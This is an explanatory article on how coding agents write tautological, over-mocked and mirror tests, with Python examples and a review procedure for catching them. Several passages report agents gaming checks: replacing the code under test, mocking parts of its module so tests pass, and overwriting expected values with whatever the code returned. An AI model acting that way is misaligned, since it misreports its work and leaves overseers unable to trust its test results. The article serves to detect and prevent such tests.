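# Tautological and Over-Mocked Tests That Coding Agents Write for Their Own Code

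## Unit tests, mocks and what it means for a test to be unable to fail

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands, including tests, over many steps with little supervision. Agents commonly write tests for their own code, and some of these tests check little or nothing. A tautological test passes whatever the code does. An over-mocked test replaces so much of the program with stand-ins that it can detect few mistakes. Both kinds can pass when the code is broken, and programmers usually take passing tests to mean that the code works.

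### The parts of a unit test

A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of a larger one, usually a single function or class, and compares what happens with what ought to happen. The piece it runs is the code under test. Programmers lay out such a test in three steps: arrange (build the inputs and whatever else the code needs), act (call the code) and assert (compare the outcome with the expected one, and fail if they differ). Here is one in Python, for a function that adds sales tax to a price:

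```python
def add_tax(net, rate):
    return net * (1 + rate)

def total(net, country, rates):
    return add_tax(net, rates.lookup(country))

def test_total_includes_tax():
    rates = Mock()                      # arrange
    rates.lookup.return_value = 0.20
    price = total(100, "FR", rates)     # act
    assert price == 120                 # assert
```

In production, `rates` would be a service that fetches tax rates over the network. The test replaces it with an object that returns 0.20 for every call.

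The comparison with 120 is the test oracle, the term for whatever determines the right result. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978 and use "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. In this test, the answer comes from outside the program. French sales tax is 20%, so 100 becomes 120.

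Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, define an oracle as a predicate o(t, p) that is true when program p passes test t. They call an oracle sound if p behaves correctly on t whenever o(t, p) is true, and complete if o(t, p) is true whenever p behaves correctly on t. The older framework they started from required only completeness, and they point out that an oracle that returns true for every program meets that requirement, because it never rejects anything.

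Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, does not solve this problem. It identifies lines that no test ran, and therefore no test checked, but a line can also run without any test checking its result. Deleting the `assert` from the test above leaves coverage at 100%. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the subtler example of a function that must return a sorted version of a list without altering the original. A test that checks only the returned list can run every line and still miss that the function reordered the original.

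### Stand-ins for real components

The object that replaced the tax service is a test double. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, took the name from the stunt double in films. A double needs the same interface as the component it replaces and only as much behaviour as the test requires. Meszaros distinguishes five kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy | Fills a slot in a call; the code never uses it | `Invoice(100, customer=object())` in a test of the arithmetic |
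| Stub | Returns an answer fixed in advance | `rates.lookup.return_value = 0.20` |
| Spy | Records the calls it receives, for the test to inspect afterwards | a mailer that appends every message to a list |
| Mock | Holds the expected calls from the start and checks the real ones against them | a bank client set to expect one `authorize("card-001", 150)` |
| Fake | Does the real job in a simpler way | a dictionary in place of a database |

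Few programmers use these names consistently. Meszaros's *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* lists the conflicts among textbooks, one of which uses "dummy" for what he calls a fake. In everyday speech "mock" covers the whole family, and Hora and Robbes (2026) use it that way in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* when they count mocks in real projects. Python's `Mock` class adds to the confusion because it can serve as most of these types. In the tax test it is a stub, because it supplies a value and the test never checks how the code requested it.

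An interaction assertion checks which calls the code made, with what arguments, and how often. Robert Martin, in a dialogue on The Clean Code Blog (2014), describes a mock as a spy that also has the expected behaviour built in, and concedes that this couples the test to the code. The coupling can be useful. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment function that may contact a bank up to three times, retrying only after a timeout. The stub bank times out on the first call and approves the second. Correct code then stops, while a faulty version keeps looping and requests a third authorisation. Both versions return true, so an assertion on the result passes for both, but an assertion that `authorize` received exactly two calls fails on the faulty version.

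### A definition of a test that cannot fail

Let F be a set of implementations with the same interface, and write T(f) for the outcome of running test T on implementation f. Then:

> T is tautological over F if T(f) passes for every f in F.

Whether a test is tautological depends on which functions F contains. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives an example of an empty test in its grading instructions. The test calls a function and then asserts `isinstance(result, type(result))`. Every object is an instance of its own type, so any implementation that returns will pass, but one that crashes will fail. The test is therefore tautological if F contains only functions that return, but if F also contains functions that crash, it is a very weak test for crashes. A test that replaces the code under test with a double can't detect even a crash, because the real function never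 runs.

Most poor tests are not quite this empty, so a graded version is more useful. Let B be the faulty members of F. The detection rate of T is

> r(T) = (number of f in B for which T(f) fails) / (number of f in B).

A tautological test has r = 0, but a test that always fails has r = 1, so r is informative only for a test that also accepts correct implementations. Agents also write tests that reject correct implementations. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents build checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. No agent produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks, and every agent's score for detecting violations was 11 to 22 points higher than its faithfulness score. The false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification.

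Nobody can list every faulty version of a real program, so in practice r has to be estimated from a sample of mutants. A mutant is a copy of the code with one small deliberate fault, such as a minus for a plus, `<=` for `<`, or a changed constant. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants the suite kills. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) mutated recently changed code in three Python libraries and found that the projects' existing tests killed 58.6% of the usable mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. They had picked changes that the existing tests did not fully cover, so these scores are weak evidence about the libraries as a whole.

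The sample of mutants has known defects. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. Mutants also differ from the current code by only a small edit, and no small edit will imitate the mistake of a programmer who misread the requirement.

### Tautological, over-mocked and mirror tests

That last defect matters because of a third kind of bad test, the mirror test, which people often group with the other two. Its expected value comes from the code it tests. Suppose `add_tax` mistakenly returns `net + rate`, so `total` gives 100.2. Someone runs it, sees 100.2, and writes `assert price == 100.2`. This test can fail, and it will when somebody fixes the bug.

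The tax example is small enough to try all three, along with the ordinary test, on one correct version and four faulty ones. The tautological test asserts `price == price`. The over-mocked test replaces the tax service, also replaces `add_tax` with a stub that returns 120, and then asserts that the price is 120.

| Version of the code | Ordinary | Tautological | Over-mocked | Mirror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
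| Correct | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Adds the rate to the price (the existing bug) | fail | pass | pass | **pass** |
| Multiplies the price by the rate alone | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Leaves out the tax | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Looks up the wrong country | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Faulty versions rejected | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Even the ordinary test would miss a lookup for the wrong country, because its stub returns 0.20 for every country. Only an interaction assertion on `lookup("FR")` would catch that fault. The over-mocked test still fails if `total` skips the tax altogether, but it doesn't run the arithmetic it is supposed to check.

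The mirror test has the same detection rate as the ordinary one, but it passes the bug that is in the code and fails the correct code that should replace it. In the terms of Staats and colleagues, its oracle is neither sound nor complete, whereas the tautological oracle is at least complete.

Coverage and mutation score therefore differ across the three tests. The tautological test runs every line, so coverage cannot expose it, but its mutation score is zero. The over-mocked test never runs the body of `add_tax`, and a coverage report will show the gap unless another test runs that line. A mirror test can do well on both measures, because mutants are altered versions of the buggy code and the test fails on most changes to that code.

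Charoosaei and colleagues call the mirror test "fault-enforcing" and measured how often it occurs. They planted faults in 145 merged changes to the three libraries, keeping only faults that the project's tests missed and that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, was shown the faulty code and wrote tests for the changed lines. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty code and the original. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the original. Only 2.4% to 4.8% failed on the faulty code and passed on the original, revealing the fault. Between 41% and 70% passed on both, which include tautological tests, over-mocked tests and valid tests of something else. The rest failed on both. In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted the check for a missing optimizer, so a default call raised an error,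 and the model wrote a test that expected the error.

A model can copy expected values from an implementation without running it. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) asked a model to judge whether assertions were correct, and its accuracy on correct assertions dropped when the accompanying code had a bug. In one case the model rejected an assertion because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it took from the implementation.

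Older test generators such as EvoSuite also copy current behaviour into tests, but they do it on purpose, to warn of later changes. This is sensible for code that people already trust, but not for code that an agent has just written.

### Why it matters who wrote the test

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs tests and other checking tools. It typically works for 1 to 30 minutes, then returns its changes with terminal logs and test outputs as "verifiable evidence" of what it did.

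Models differ widely in how often they write tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models from late 2025, each working on the same 500 GitHub issues with only a command line. The prompt suggested testing edge cases and left the rest to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files on 83.6% of the issues, and GPT-5.2 on 2.4%. In the successful runs that contained tests, the first test file appeared on average 41% of the way through, and the agent ran its test files about five times. The files contained more statements that print values than assertions. A print statement has no oracle, so the model has to read the value and judge whether it looks right.

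When a test fails, the agent has to decide what to change. Liang and colleagues note that the fault may lie in the code, the test, the environment or the reading of the requirement. The agent can make the test pass by correcting the code or by replacing the expected value with whatever the code returned, but the second edit removes the evidence of the violation the test had just found. A tool that keeps only passing tests also removes such evidence because, as Charoosaei and colleagues point out, it discards every test that revealed a fault in the code it was given.

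How much a passing test should raise confidence in the code depends on the probability of a pass if the code is correct divided by the probability of a pass if it is faulty. If the four faults in the table are equally likely, this ratio is 1 ÷ ¼ = 4 for the ordinary test, 1 ÷ ¾ ≈ 1.3 for the over-mocked test, and 1 for the tautological test. A ratio of 1 means a pass is no evidence that the code is correct. If an agent always copies expected values from the code, the ratio is also 1 for a mirror test when the agent writes it, because the test passes whether or not the code is correct, although it can fail later.

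A coding agent that tests its own code writes the code, chooses the oracle, decides how to handle failures and reports the result. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways engineers may rely too much on this arrangement, including accepting an agent's expected results on weak evidence and accepting, without checking, its claims about what a test shows. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often engineers do either.

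Anthropic's *Best practices* for its own agent advises users to have it show the test output instead of asserting success. That helps against an agent that never ran the tests, but an empty test also produces a genuine log. The same guide suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result, so that the agent doing the work does not also grade it. Liang and colleagues instead emphasise the source of the expected behaviour. Agents that share a model and a context may also share errors, but a checker that consults an independent source, such as the written requirement, adds evidence even when it runs on the same model.

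## How to recognise a test that checks only its own mocks

The function below refunds part of an order. Suppose it lives in a module called `shop`:

```python
def refund(order_id, amount, gateway, ledger):
    order = ledger.read(order_id)
    left = order.paid - order.refunded
    if amount > left:
        raise RefundTooLarge(amount, left)
    gateway.send(order.card, amount)
    ledger.record(order_id, amount)
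    return left - amount
```

The gateway is the payment service that returns money to the customer's card, and the ledger is the shop's record of orders and refunds. Order A1 has 100 paid and 30 refunded, so 70 is left, and a refund of 50 should leave 20. Tests of this function need to check the number it returns, the payment, the ledger entry, and the refusal of any refund larger than what is left.

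Each of the next six tests passes on a version of `refund` that gets at least one of these wrong. Most of them use a helper that builds a mock ledger holding the order:

```python
def mock_ledger():
    ledger = Mock()
    ledger.read.return_value = Order(card="card-7", paid=100, refunded=30)
    return ledger
```

### The test replaces the function it should check

```python
import shop

def test_refund_leaves_20():
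    with patch("shop.refund", return_value=20):
        assert shop.refund("A1", 50, Mock(), Mock()) == 20
```

`patch` replaces `refund` in the module with a mock until the `with` block ends. The next line calls that mock, which returns 20. The test would still pass if the body of the real function were `raise NotImplementedError`.

A test that patches `refund` and checks only the mock fails only if someone deletes or renames `refund`, because `patch` won't replace a name that doesn't exist. The option `create=True` removes even that check. The documentation for *unittest.mock*, Python's standard mocking module, calls the option dangerous for this reason.

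If the test file began with `from shop import refund` and the test called plain `refund(...)`, the test would use its own reference to the original function, which the patch would not replace. The real code would run and crash, since a bare `Mock` doesn't support subtraction. So a reader has to compare the name in the patch with the name in the call to tell whether the test runs the real function.

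Similar function names can also make a reasonable test look empty. Hora and Robbes reproduce a test from the machine-learning library MLflow that patches `mlflow.evaluate`, calls a different function, `mlflow.genai.evaluate`, and asserts that the mock received one call. The test, `test_input_is_optional_if_trace_is_provided`, would fail if `mlflow.genai.evaluate` rejected the data before calling `mlflow.evaluate`, so it is a fair check of the behaviour described in its name.

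It is unclear how often agents replace the code under test. In *Why Testing After with AI Is Even Worse*, Bar-Zeev reports hearing from many developers that agents do this, and adds that agents sometimes mock parts of the module under test to make tests pass. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) lists replacing the code under test among common patterns, but it cites Bar-Zeev's post for this, so both sources rely on the same anecdotes.

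### The expected value comes from the mock

```python
def test_refund_updates_the_balance():
    ledger = mock_ledger()
    ledger.balance.return_value = 20
    refund("A1", 50, Mock(), ledger)
    assert ledger.balance("A1") == 20
```

The real function does run this time, and the last line looks like a question to the ledger about the new balance. But the 20 goes straight from the second line of the test to the last one. `refund` never handles it. The test passes for any implementation that returns without crashing, including one that pays nothing and records nothing. (The real ledger has no `balance` method either. `Mock` invented it when the test first used the name.)

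*Writing Tests with AI*, from the JavaScript testing framework Vitest, tells reviewers to watch for assertions on the mock itself. Reviewers can easily apply this advice too broadly and reject useful tests that rely on mocked values. The helper also sets two values, 100 and 30, but a test that expects `refund` to return 20 is fine because 20 appears nowhere in the set-up and the function has to do the subtraction to produce it.

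Some functions are meant to pass a value along unchanged, such as a receipt number from the gateway. A test of such a function has to assert the value planted in the mock, and it fails if the function drops that value. Python's `sentinel` objects are designed for this case because each one is unique, so the code can't return it by accident.

The official example for `sentinel` replaces a method with a mock, calls that same method, and asserts that it returned the mock's return value. An example in the quick guide patches a method, calls it, and asserts that the call took place. Both demonstrate the library well, but anyone who copied them into a test suite and changed only the names would be testing `Mock` instead of their own code.

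### The test checks only that calls happened

```python
def test_refund_processes_the_refund():
    gateway, ledger = Mock(), mock_ledger()
    refund("A1", 50, gateway, ledger)
    gateway.send.assert_called_once()
    ledger.record.assert_called_once()
```

A version with `gateway.send(order.card, order.paid)` passes this test even though it sends 100 to a customer who asked for 50. A version without the limit or one that returns nothing also passes.

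One problem is that the test doesn't check the call's arguments. Ning and colleagues list five things that interaction assertions can check: whether a call happens, how often, with what arguments, in what order, and whether the code makes calls it should not. This test checks only the first two. If the third line were `gateway.send.assert_called_once_with("card-7", 50)`, the test would catch the wrong amount.

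The order of calls in `refund` also matters. If the code writes to the ledger first and the gateway then fails, the ledger shows a refund that the customer never received. Two separate mocks don't record the order of calls between them, but a tester can attach both to one parent mock, which records all the calls in sequence.

Even a complete set of call checks would not verify the returned number, and it would cover the limit only if one of the tests used a refund amount above it.

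*Test state, not interactions*, a blog post about AI-written tests, gives an example in Go. A `CreateUser` method passes a name to the database and returns any error. The test expects one call to `InsertUser("alice")`, and the mock database returns no error. If someone then changes `CreateUser` to ignore database errors and always report success, the test still passes.

The post attributes the missed bug to mocks in general, but I think the test missed it because its mock was never set up to fail. A second test that stubbed a "duplicate user" error and asserted that the caller received it would have caught the bug. The post's solution is an in-memory database that rejects a name it already holds, so adding alice twice produces the error without a stub. A plain `Mock` gateway in the refund tests can hide the same kind of bug, because it never declines a payment.

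### The test checks a copy of the code

```python
def calculate_left(paid, refunded, amount):
    left = paid - refunded
    if amount > left:
        raise ValueError("refund too large")
    return left - amount

def test_refund_leaves_20():
    assert calculate_left(100, 30, 50) == 20
```

This test has no mocks, and its assertion is exact and expects the right answer, 20. But `calculate_left` is defined in the test file, and nothing there imports `shop`, so the test passes for every implementation of `refund` and would still pass if someone deleted `shop`.

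blog.ploeh.dk's *AI generated tests as ceremony* (2026) includes a thought experiment about a program that appears to run tests and has no connection with the real system. A pasted copy is a small case of it. It is also hard to spot in review, because the logic on the screen is correct and resembles the production code line by line. The copy was probably accurate when the agent made it. From then on the two can drift apart without any test noticing.

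As with the over-mocked tax test, a coverage report can expose this test and the one that patches `refund`, unless another test runs the real function.

### The check is too loose

```python
def test_refund_pays_the_customer():
    gateway = Mock()
    refund("A1", 50, gateway, mock_ledger())
    assert any(c.args == ("card-7", 50)
               for c in gateway.send.call_args_list)
```

`call_args_list` holds every call to `send`, and `any` returns true if at least one of them matches. If a retry loop or a duplicated line makes `refund` pay twice, the test still passes even though the customer receives 100.

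Python's built-in assertions differ a good deal in strictness, and their names don't always show it. The table shows how six checks treat three faulty versions of `refund`. One version pays 50 twice, one pays 100 once, and one pays the right amount but then makes an unrequested call to `gateway.block(order.card)`.

| Check after a refund of 50 | Pays 50 twice | Pays 100 | Also blocks the card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
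| `gateway.send.assert_called()` | pass | pass | pass |
| `gateway.send.assert_any_call("card-7", 50)` | pass | fail | pass |
| `gateway.send.assert_called_with("card-7", 50)` | pass | fail | pass |
| `gateway.send.assert_called_once()` | fail | pass | pass |
| `gateway.send.assert_called_once_with("card-7", 50)` | fail | fail | pass |
| `assert gateway.mock_calls == [call.send("card-7", 50)]` | fail | fail | fail |

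Surprisingly, `assert_called_with` accepts the double payment, because it checks only the most recent call. `assert_has_calls` has a similar gap, because it allows extra calls before and after the expected ones.

The constant `ANY` equals everything, so using it loosens any of these checks further. For example, `assert_called_once_with(ANY, 50)` passes even if the code sends the payment to the wrong card. `ANY` is legitimate for some values, such as a timestamp that the test can't predict.

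Assertions about results can be just as loose. Vitest's developers give the example of a test that creates a user and then asserts only that the user is defined, which passes for almost any value. The equivalent for `refund` is `assert refund(...) is not None`, which passes whatever number `refund` returns.

A strict check can also fail when the code is correct. The last check in the table would fail if somebody added a harmless call to see whether the gateway was online. That seems acceptable for code that handles money. Models find strict checks hard to write. Ning and colleagues found that language models and coding agents were better at choosing which dependency to mock than at reproducing the arguments and call counts in developers' own assertions.

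### The expected value repeats the bug

Suppose the agent forgot earlier refunds and wrote `left = order.paid`. It then wrote this mirror test:

```python
def test_partial_refund():
    assert refund("A1", 50, Mock(), mock_ledger()) == 50
```

The faulty code computes 100 − 50 and returns 50, so the test passes, but it would fail on correct code, which returns 20. The same bug lets a customer who has already been refunded 30 claim another 100, for a total of 130 on a purchase of 100.

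The test looks correct because it calls the real function and compares the result with an exact number. A reader can find the mistake only by working out the answer from the requirement, subtracting 30 and 50 from the 100 paid.

*Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken* (Zilberfeld, 2026) shows the same thing with a function that checks whether a credit card has expired. A card is valid until the end of its printed month, but the code compares today's date with the first of that month. The AI tool Zilberfeld used wrote two tests. The one for a card that expired a year earlier is sound. The other is a mirror test, although Zilberfeld calls it tautological. It asserts that a card marked September 2026 has already expired by 16 September 2026.

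The expected value can also be a formula, such as `expected = order.paid - 50`, which looks more careful than a literal 50 but contains the same mistake.

A test can also miss the bug when every number in it is correct. If the order in the test had no earlier refunds, correct code and faulty code would both return 50, and the test would pass either way. The helper includes the 30 so that the two results differ.

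### How Python's Mock hides mistakes

The invented `balance` method raises no error because `Mock`, by default, creates any attribute the first time code uses it. Calling that attribute works with any arguments and returns another `Mock`, which counts as true in an `if`. A test can therefore pass against an interface that doesn't exist.

Suppose the agent writes `ledger.write(order_id, amount)`, but the real ledger has only `record`. With a plain `Mock`, every test that checks only the payment and the returned number will pass. In production, the line raises an error just after the payment goes through.

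The remedy is a specification, which ties the mock to a real class:

```python
ledger = create_autospec(Ledger, instance=True)
gateway = create_autospec(Gateway, instance=True)
```

Now `ledger.write` raises an `AttributeError`, and `gateway.send(50)` raises a `TypeError` because an argument is missing. `Mock(spec=Gateway)` is simpler, but it checks attribute names and not method arguments. If there is no class to copy, a tester can set up the mock and then call `seal` on it, which stops it from creating new attributes.

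Autospec copies only names and signatures. It accepts `gateway.send(amount, order.card)`, which has its arguments in the wrong order, because the number of arguments is correct. The test still supplies the return values. Autospec makes the test with `balance` crash, but it doesn't fix the main fault in any of the six tests above.

Autospec can also make a test fail on correct code. Many classes create attributes inside `__init__`, and autospec doesn't find those when it inspects the class, so using one on the mock raises an error. Python's documentation gives limitations like this as the reason autospec is not the default.

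Typed languages already provide some of this protection. In the Go example, renaming `InsertUser` stops the mock test from compiling. The post describes this as a nuisance, and it is one when the behaviour hasn't changed, but the compile error is also a warning. A Python programmer using a plain `Mock` doesn't get that warning.

A mock's specification can be empty. In *Disallow Mock spec arguments from being Mocks*, Suozzo (2021) reported a common mistake in large Python code bases, where a test applies autospec to something that an earlier patch has already replaced. The new mock then copies a mock and accepts anything. *Restrict use of Mock objects as specs*, a change made to Python soon afterwards, blocks this.

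Misspelled assertions were more of a problem before Python 3.5. Assertion methods are attributes of the mock, so a misspelled one became a new attribute and the line passed. Since 3.5, `Mock` has raised an error for unknown names that begin with `assert` or the misspelling `assret`, and Python 3.10 added `asert`, `aseert` and `assrt`. One example in the current autospec guide is out of date and still shows such a typo passing. The CPython bug report *Inappropriateness in unittest documentation with actual behavior* pointed out the mismatch.

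That left a mistake that is easier to make, because it reads like English:

```python
assert gateway.send.called_once_with("card-7", 999)
```

In older versions of Python, `assert mock.called_once_with(...)` passes whatever the arguments, because `called_once_with` is not a real method and accessing it creates a new mock, which is truthy. The correct method is `assert_called_once_with`. On Python's discussion forum, the developer who proposed a fix reported more than 500 of these mistakes in a private code base of several million lines. More than half of the assertions failed once corrected. The count comes from one company's code and nobody else has checked it, but it suggests that such lines can hide real failures for years.

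Since Python 3.12, Mock has raised an `AttributeError` when a test uses a name from a forbidden list, which Klein (2023) added in *Raise an AttributeError when the assert_ prefix is forgotten when using Mock*. The upgrade exposed at least one broken test at the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, according to its *Fix call to mock.called_once_with in tests*. A project on an older Python can get the same check from version 5.0.1 of the separate `mock` package, according to the changelog in Fuchsia's copy.

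A list catches only the names on it. With a plain `Mock`, this is how Python 3.12 and later treat five bad lines:

| Line in the test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| `gateway.send.assret_called_once()` | error (since 3.5) |
| `assert gateway.send.called_once_with("card-7", 999)` | error (since 3.12) |
| `gateway.send.asset_called_once()` | pass |
| `assert gateway.send.called_twice()` | pass |
| `gateway.send.assert_called_once` | pass |

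The last line has no parentheses, so Python looks up the method but never runs it. Autospec turns `asset_called_once` and `called_twice` into errors, but it doesn't catch the missing parentheses.

### Three tests that can fail

A sound version needs a ledger that remembers refunds and a gateway that remembers payments. Neither takes much code:

```python
class InMemoryLedger:
    def __init__(self, orders):
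        self.orders = orders

    def read(self, order_id):
        return copy(self.orders[order_id])

    def record(self, order_id, amount):
        self.orders[order_id].refunded += amount

class RecordingGateway:
    def __init__(self):
        self.payments = []

    def send(self, card, amount):
        self.payments.append((card, amount))

def one_order():
    order = Order(card="card-7", paid=100, refunded=30)
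    return InMemoryLedger({"A1": order}), RecordingGateway()
```

The `copy` in `read` is easy to leave out. Without it, the ledger would hand over its own order object, and a faulty `refund` could write `order.refunded += amount`, never call `record`, and pass. A real database would lose that refund. (The Go post's fake database also returns a copy of its list of users.)

The tests refund 50, then exactly the 70 that is left, then 71:

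```python
def test_refund_50_leaves_20():
    ledger, gateway = one_order()
    assert refund("A1", 50, gateway, ledger) == 20
    assert gateway.payments == [("card-7", 50)]
    assert ledger.read("A1").refunded == 80

def test_refund_70_leaves_nothing():
    ledger, gateway = one_order()
    assert refund("A1", 70, gateway, ledger) == 0
    assert gateway.payments == [("card-7", 70)]
    assert ledger.read("A1").refunded == 100

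def test_refund_71_is_too_much():
    ledger, gateway = one_order()
    with pytest.raises(RefundTooLarge):
        refund("A1", 71, gateway, ledger)
    assert gateway.payments == []
    assert ledger.read("A1").refunded == 30
```

All the expected numbers come from arithmetic on the order. Code that ignores earlier refunds returns 50 in the first test and accepts the refund of 71 in the third. Writing `>=` instead of `>` makes the second test fail, because the code then rejects a refund of exactly 70. The double payment causes a failure because the full list of payments must match.

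The last two lines of the third test catch a version that pays first and checks the limit afterwards. Naming the exception also matters, because `pytest.raises(Exception)` would accept a crash caused by a typo.

The ledger here is a fake and the gateway is a spy, so these tests do check calls. The number of calls and their arguments matter very much for a payment, although *Test state, not interactions* holds that they don't matter and so seems to rule out checking them. Python Basics' *Limitations of mocking* makes an exception for payment services and email, where a test can't practically observe the effect and has to check that the code made the right call.

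The three tests still miss some faults. The gateway in these tests never fails, so they also pass for code that ignores a declined payment or writes to the ledger before it pays. They also don't check negative amounts. `refund("A1", -10, ...)` gets past the limit, sends −10 to the gateway and returns 80. The stated requirement doesn't cover that case, so somebody has to decide what should happen before anyone can write the test.

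### A procedure for reading a test

Searching for missing assertions will not find most of these tests. The patched function, the planted balance, the pasted copy and the mirror test all contain an equality check. Banik and colleagues used text patterns to sort agents' test files by the kinds of assertion in them, and put equality checks in their strong group. They acknowledge that this method detects whether a comparison exists, but not whether it compares the right thing. Someone has to read the test to find that out, and the steps below save time by starting with the quickest.

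1. **Find the call to the real code.** Look for the line that runs the function named in the test, then follow the import to see where that function lives. If it lives in the test file, or if a patch has replaced the name, stop there: the test is empty.

2. **List what the test replaces.** Include every `Mock`, `patch` and `monkeypatch`, and look beyond the body of the test. Shared fixtures can replace things, and a `patch` placed on a test class applies to every test method in it. Then compare the list with the test's name. A test called "refund respects the limit" should not have a stub where the limit calculation used to be. For each plain `Mock`, check that the methods it stands in for exist.

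3. **Trace each expected value to its source.** If the value came from a `return_value`, ask whether the code under test did anything with it on the way. If it is a bare number, work it out by hand from the requirement, without looking at the implementation. If nobody can say where the number came from, it may well have come from running the code.

4. **Ask what fault would turn the test red.** Name a specific one, such as "it pays twice" or "it forgets the earlier 30", and follow it through to the assertion that would fail. Loose checks and call-only checks usually come to light here. If the only answer is "it crashes", the test does little more than run the code.

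A careful reader can still get the fourth step wrong. blog.ploeh.dk warns that even a proper review may miss a tautological assertion, and recommends breaking the function on purpose, checking that the test fails, and then undoing the change. For `refund`, that means changing `left = order.paid - order.refunded` to `left = order.paid` and running the tests again.

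## When a mock is justified, and what programmers already knew about bad ones

Even the three sound tests of `refund` used a stand-in for the payment gateway, because a test suite shouldn't move real money. Programmers have argued since the early 2000s about where else stand-ins belong. They ran into most of the problems described in the last section long before coding agents existed.

### What mocks are good for

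Mocks make tests run faster. Martin (2014), in *When to Mock*, expects a large web application's test suite to take dozens of minutes, perhaps hours, without mocks, because databases and network services are thousands of times slower than ordinary instructions. Speed matters more in larger suites. Trenk and Bly, in *Test Doubles*, a chapter on how Google tests its software, suggest that an extra second per test may be reasonable for five tests but not for 500.

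Real dependencies can also make a test fail when nothing is wrong with the code. A test that reads a web page fails if the server is overloaded or somebody edits the page, and a test that depends on the system clock may pass today and fail next month. Developers who see many failures like these start to ignore test failures, including the few that point to a bug. Using a real card service would also incur a fee on every test run, and using a real mail server would send email to customers.

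Stubs can produce rare errors on demand. For example, a stub can time out on one request and approve the next every time a test runs, which programmers can't arrange with a real bank.

Finally, the calls may be the behaviour to test. A cache stores answers so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. If the cache is broken, the program returns the right answers more slowly, so a test that checks only the answers still passes. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, generally prefers real objects to mocks but recommends checking the calls here. For instance, the test can require that the code reads the database no more than once.

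### A bug in the number of calls

The payment function from the first section is another case where the calls matter. It may ask the bank for authorisation up to three times, but it should retry only after a timeout. Ning and colleagues wrote their example in Java. In Python, the correct version looks like this:

```python
def charge(bank, card, amount):
    for _ in range(3):
        try:
            return bank.authorize(card, amount)
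        except TimeoutError:
            pass
    return False
```

The faulty version stores the bank's answer instead of returning it:

```python
def charge(bank, card, amount):
    ok = False
    for _ in range(3):
        try:
            ok = bank.authorize(card, amount)
        except TimeoutError:
            pass
    return ok
```

The test makes the first request time out:

```python
def test_charge_stops_after_approval():
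    bank = Mock()
    bank.authorize.side_effect = [TimeoutError(), True, True]
    assert charge(bank, "card-001", 150) is True
    assert bank.authorize.call_args_list == [call("card-001", 150)] * 2
```

| Request | Bank's answer | Correct version | Faulty version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | timeout | tries again | tries again |
| 2 | approved | returns `True` | stores `True` and keeps looping |
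| 3 | approved | never sends it | stores `True`, then returns it |

Both versions pass the first assertion, but the faulty one sends a third request and fails the second.

The third value in the stub affects how the test exposes the bug. If the list held only two values, the faulty version would exhaust it and `Mock` would raise a `StopIteration` error. The test would then fail even without the check on calls, but the error message would be confusing. If the third value were `False`, the faulty version would return `False` after the bank had approved the payment, and the first assertion would catch it. So a test of the result can expose this bug, but only if its author anticipates a third request and gives it a different answer, which takes more foresight than counting the requests.

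In the stub, a timeout also means that nothing happened at the bank, but a real bank may have approved the first request and lost the reply. In that case even the correct version gets the payment authorised twice, and the test still passes. Whether the customer pays twice depends on whether the bank recognises a repeated request, which no test with this stub can check.

### What developers mock, and why

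In *To Mock or Not To Mock* (2017), Spadini, Aniche and colleagues studied four Java systems that routinely use mocks: SonarQube, the Spring Framework, VRaptor and Alura, a commercial e-learning site. A quarter of the test files contained at least one mock. The researchers classified 2,178 sampled dependencies by hand, interviewed one developer from each of three of the projects, and surveyed 105 other developers.

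Whether developers mocked a class depended heavily on what it did. They mocked roughly 70% of the databases, web services and other external dependencies in the sample, but only 36% of the classes that hold business rules, such as an order or a customer. They almost never mocked Java's standard libraries. The survey answers were similar. About 82% of respondents said they always or almost always mock web services, and about 71% said the same of databases.

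The 2017 paper supports the claim that developers mostly mock things that are awkward to use in a test. Ning and colleagues later cite it for a stronger claim, that developers introduce 83% of tests with mocks because the real dependency is hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable, but that figure isn't in the paper. The study couldn't easily have produced it, since the researchers asked developers about their reasons in general and didn't determine the reason for each test. The closest figure in the paper is the 82% for web services, which measures something else.

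The developers' stated reasons matched the code less closely when it came to coupling. Nearly half of the respondents said they always or almost always mock a class that is tightly coupled to others, but in the four systems, mocked classes were on average slightly less coupled and less complex than the rest. The researchers judged both differences negligible. Speed also mattered less than the usual argument suggests. Half of the respondents said they never or almost never mock a class because it is slow, although one interviewee complained that his project's database tests took 40 minutes.

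Of the classes that developers mocked at least once, about 70% also appeared unmocked in other tests. SonarQube, for example, has a class called `IssueChangeDao` that reads changes to issues from a database. Four test files use it. One tests the class itself and another tests a web service together with its database, so both use the real class. The other two mock it while testing classes that depend on it. A project therefore can't decide when to mock from a list of classes that are always or never safe to mock.

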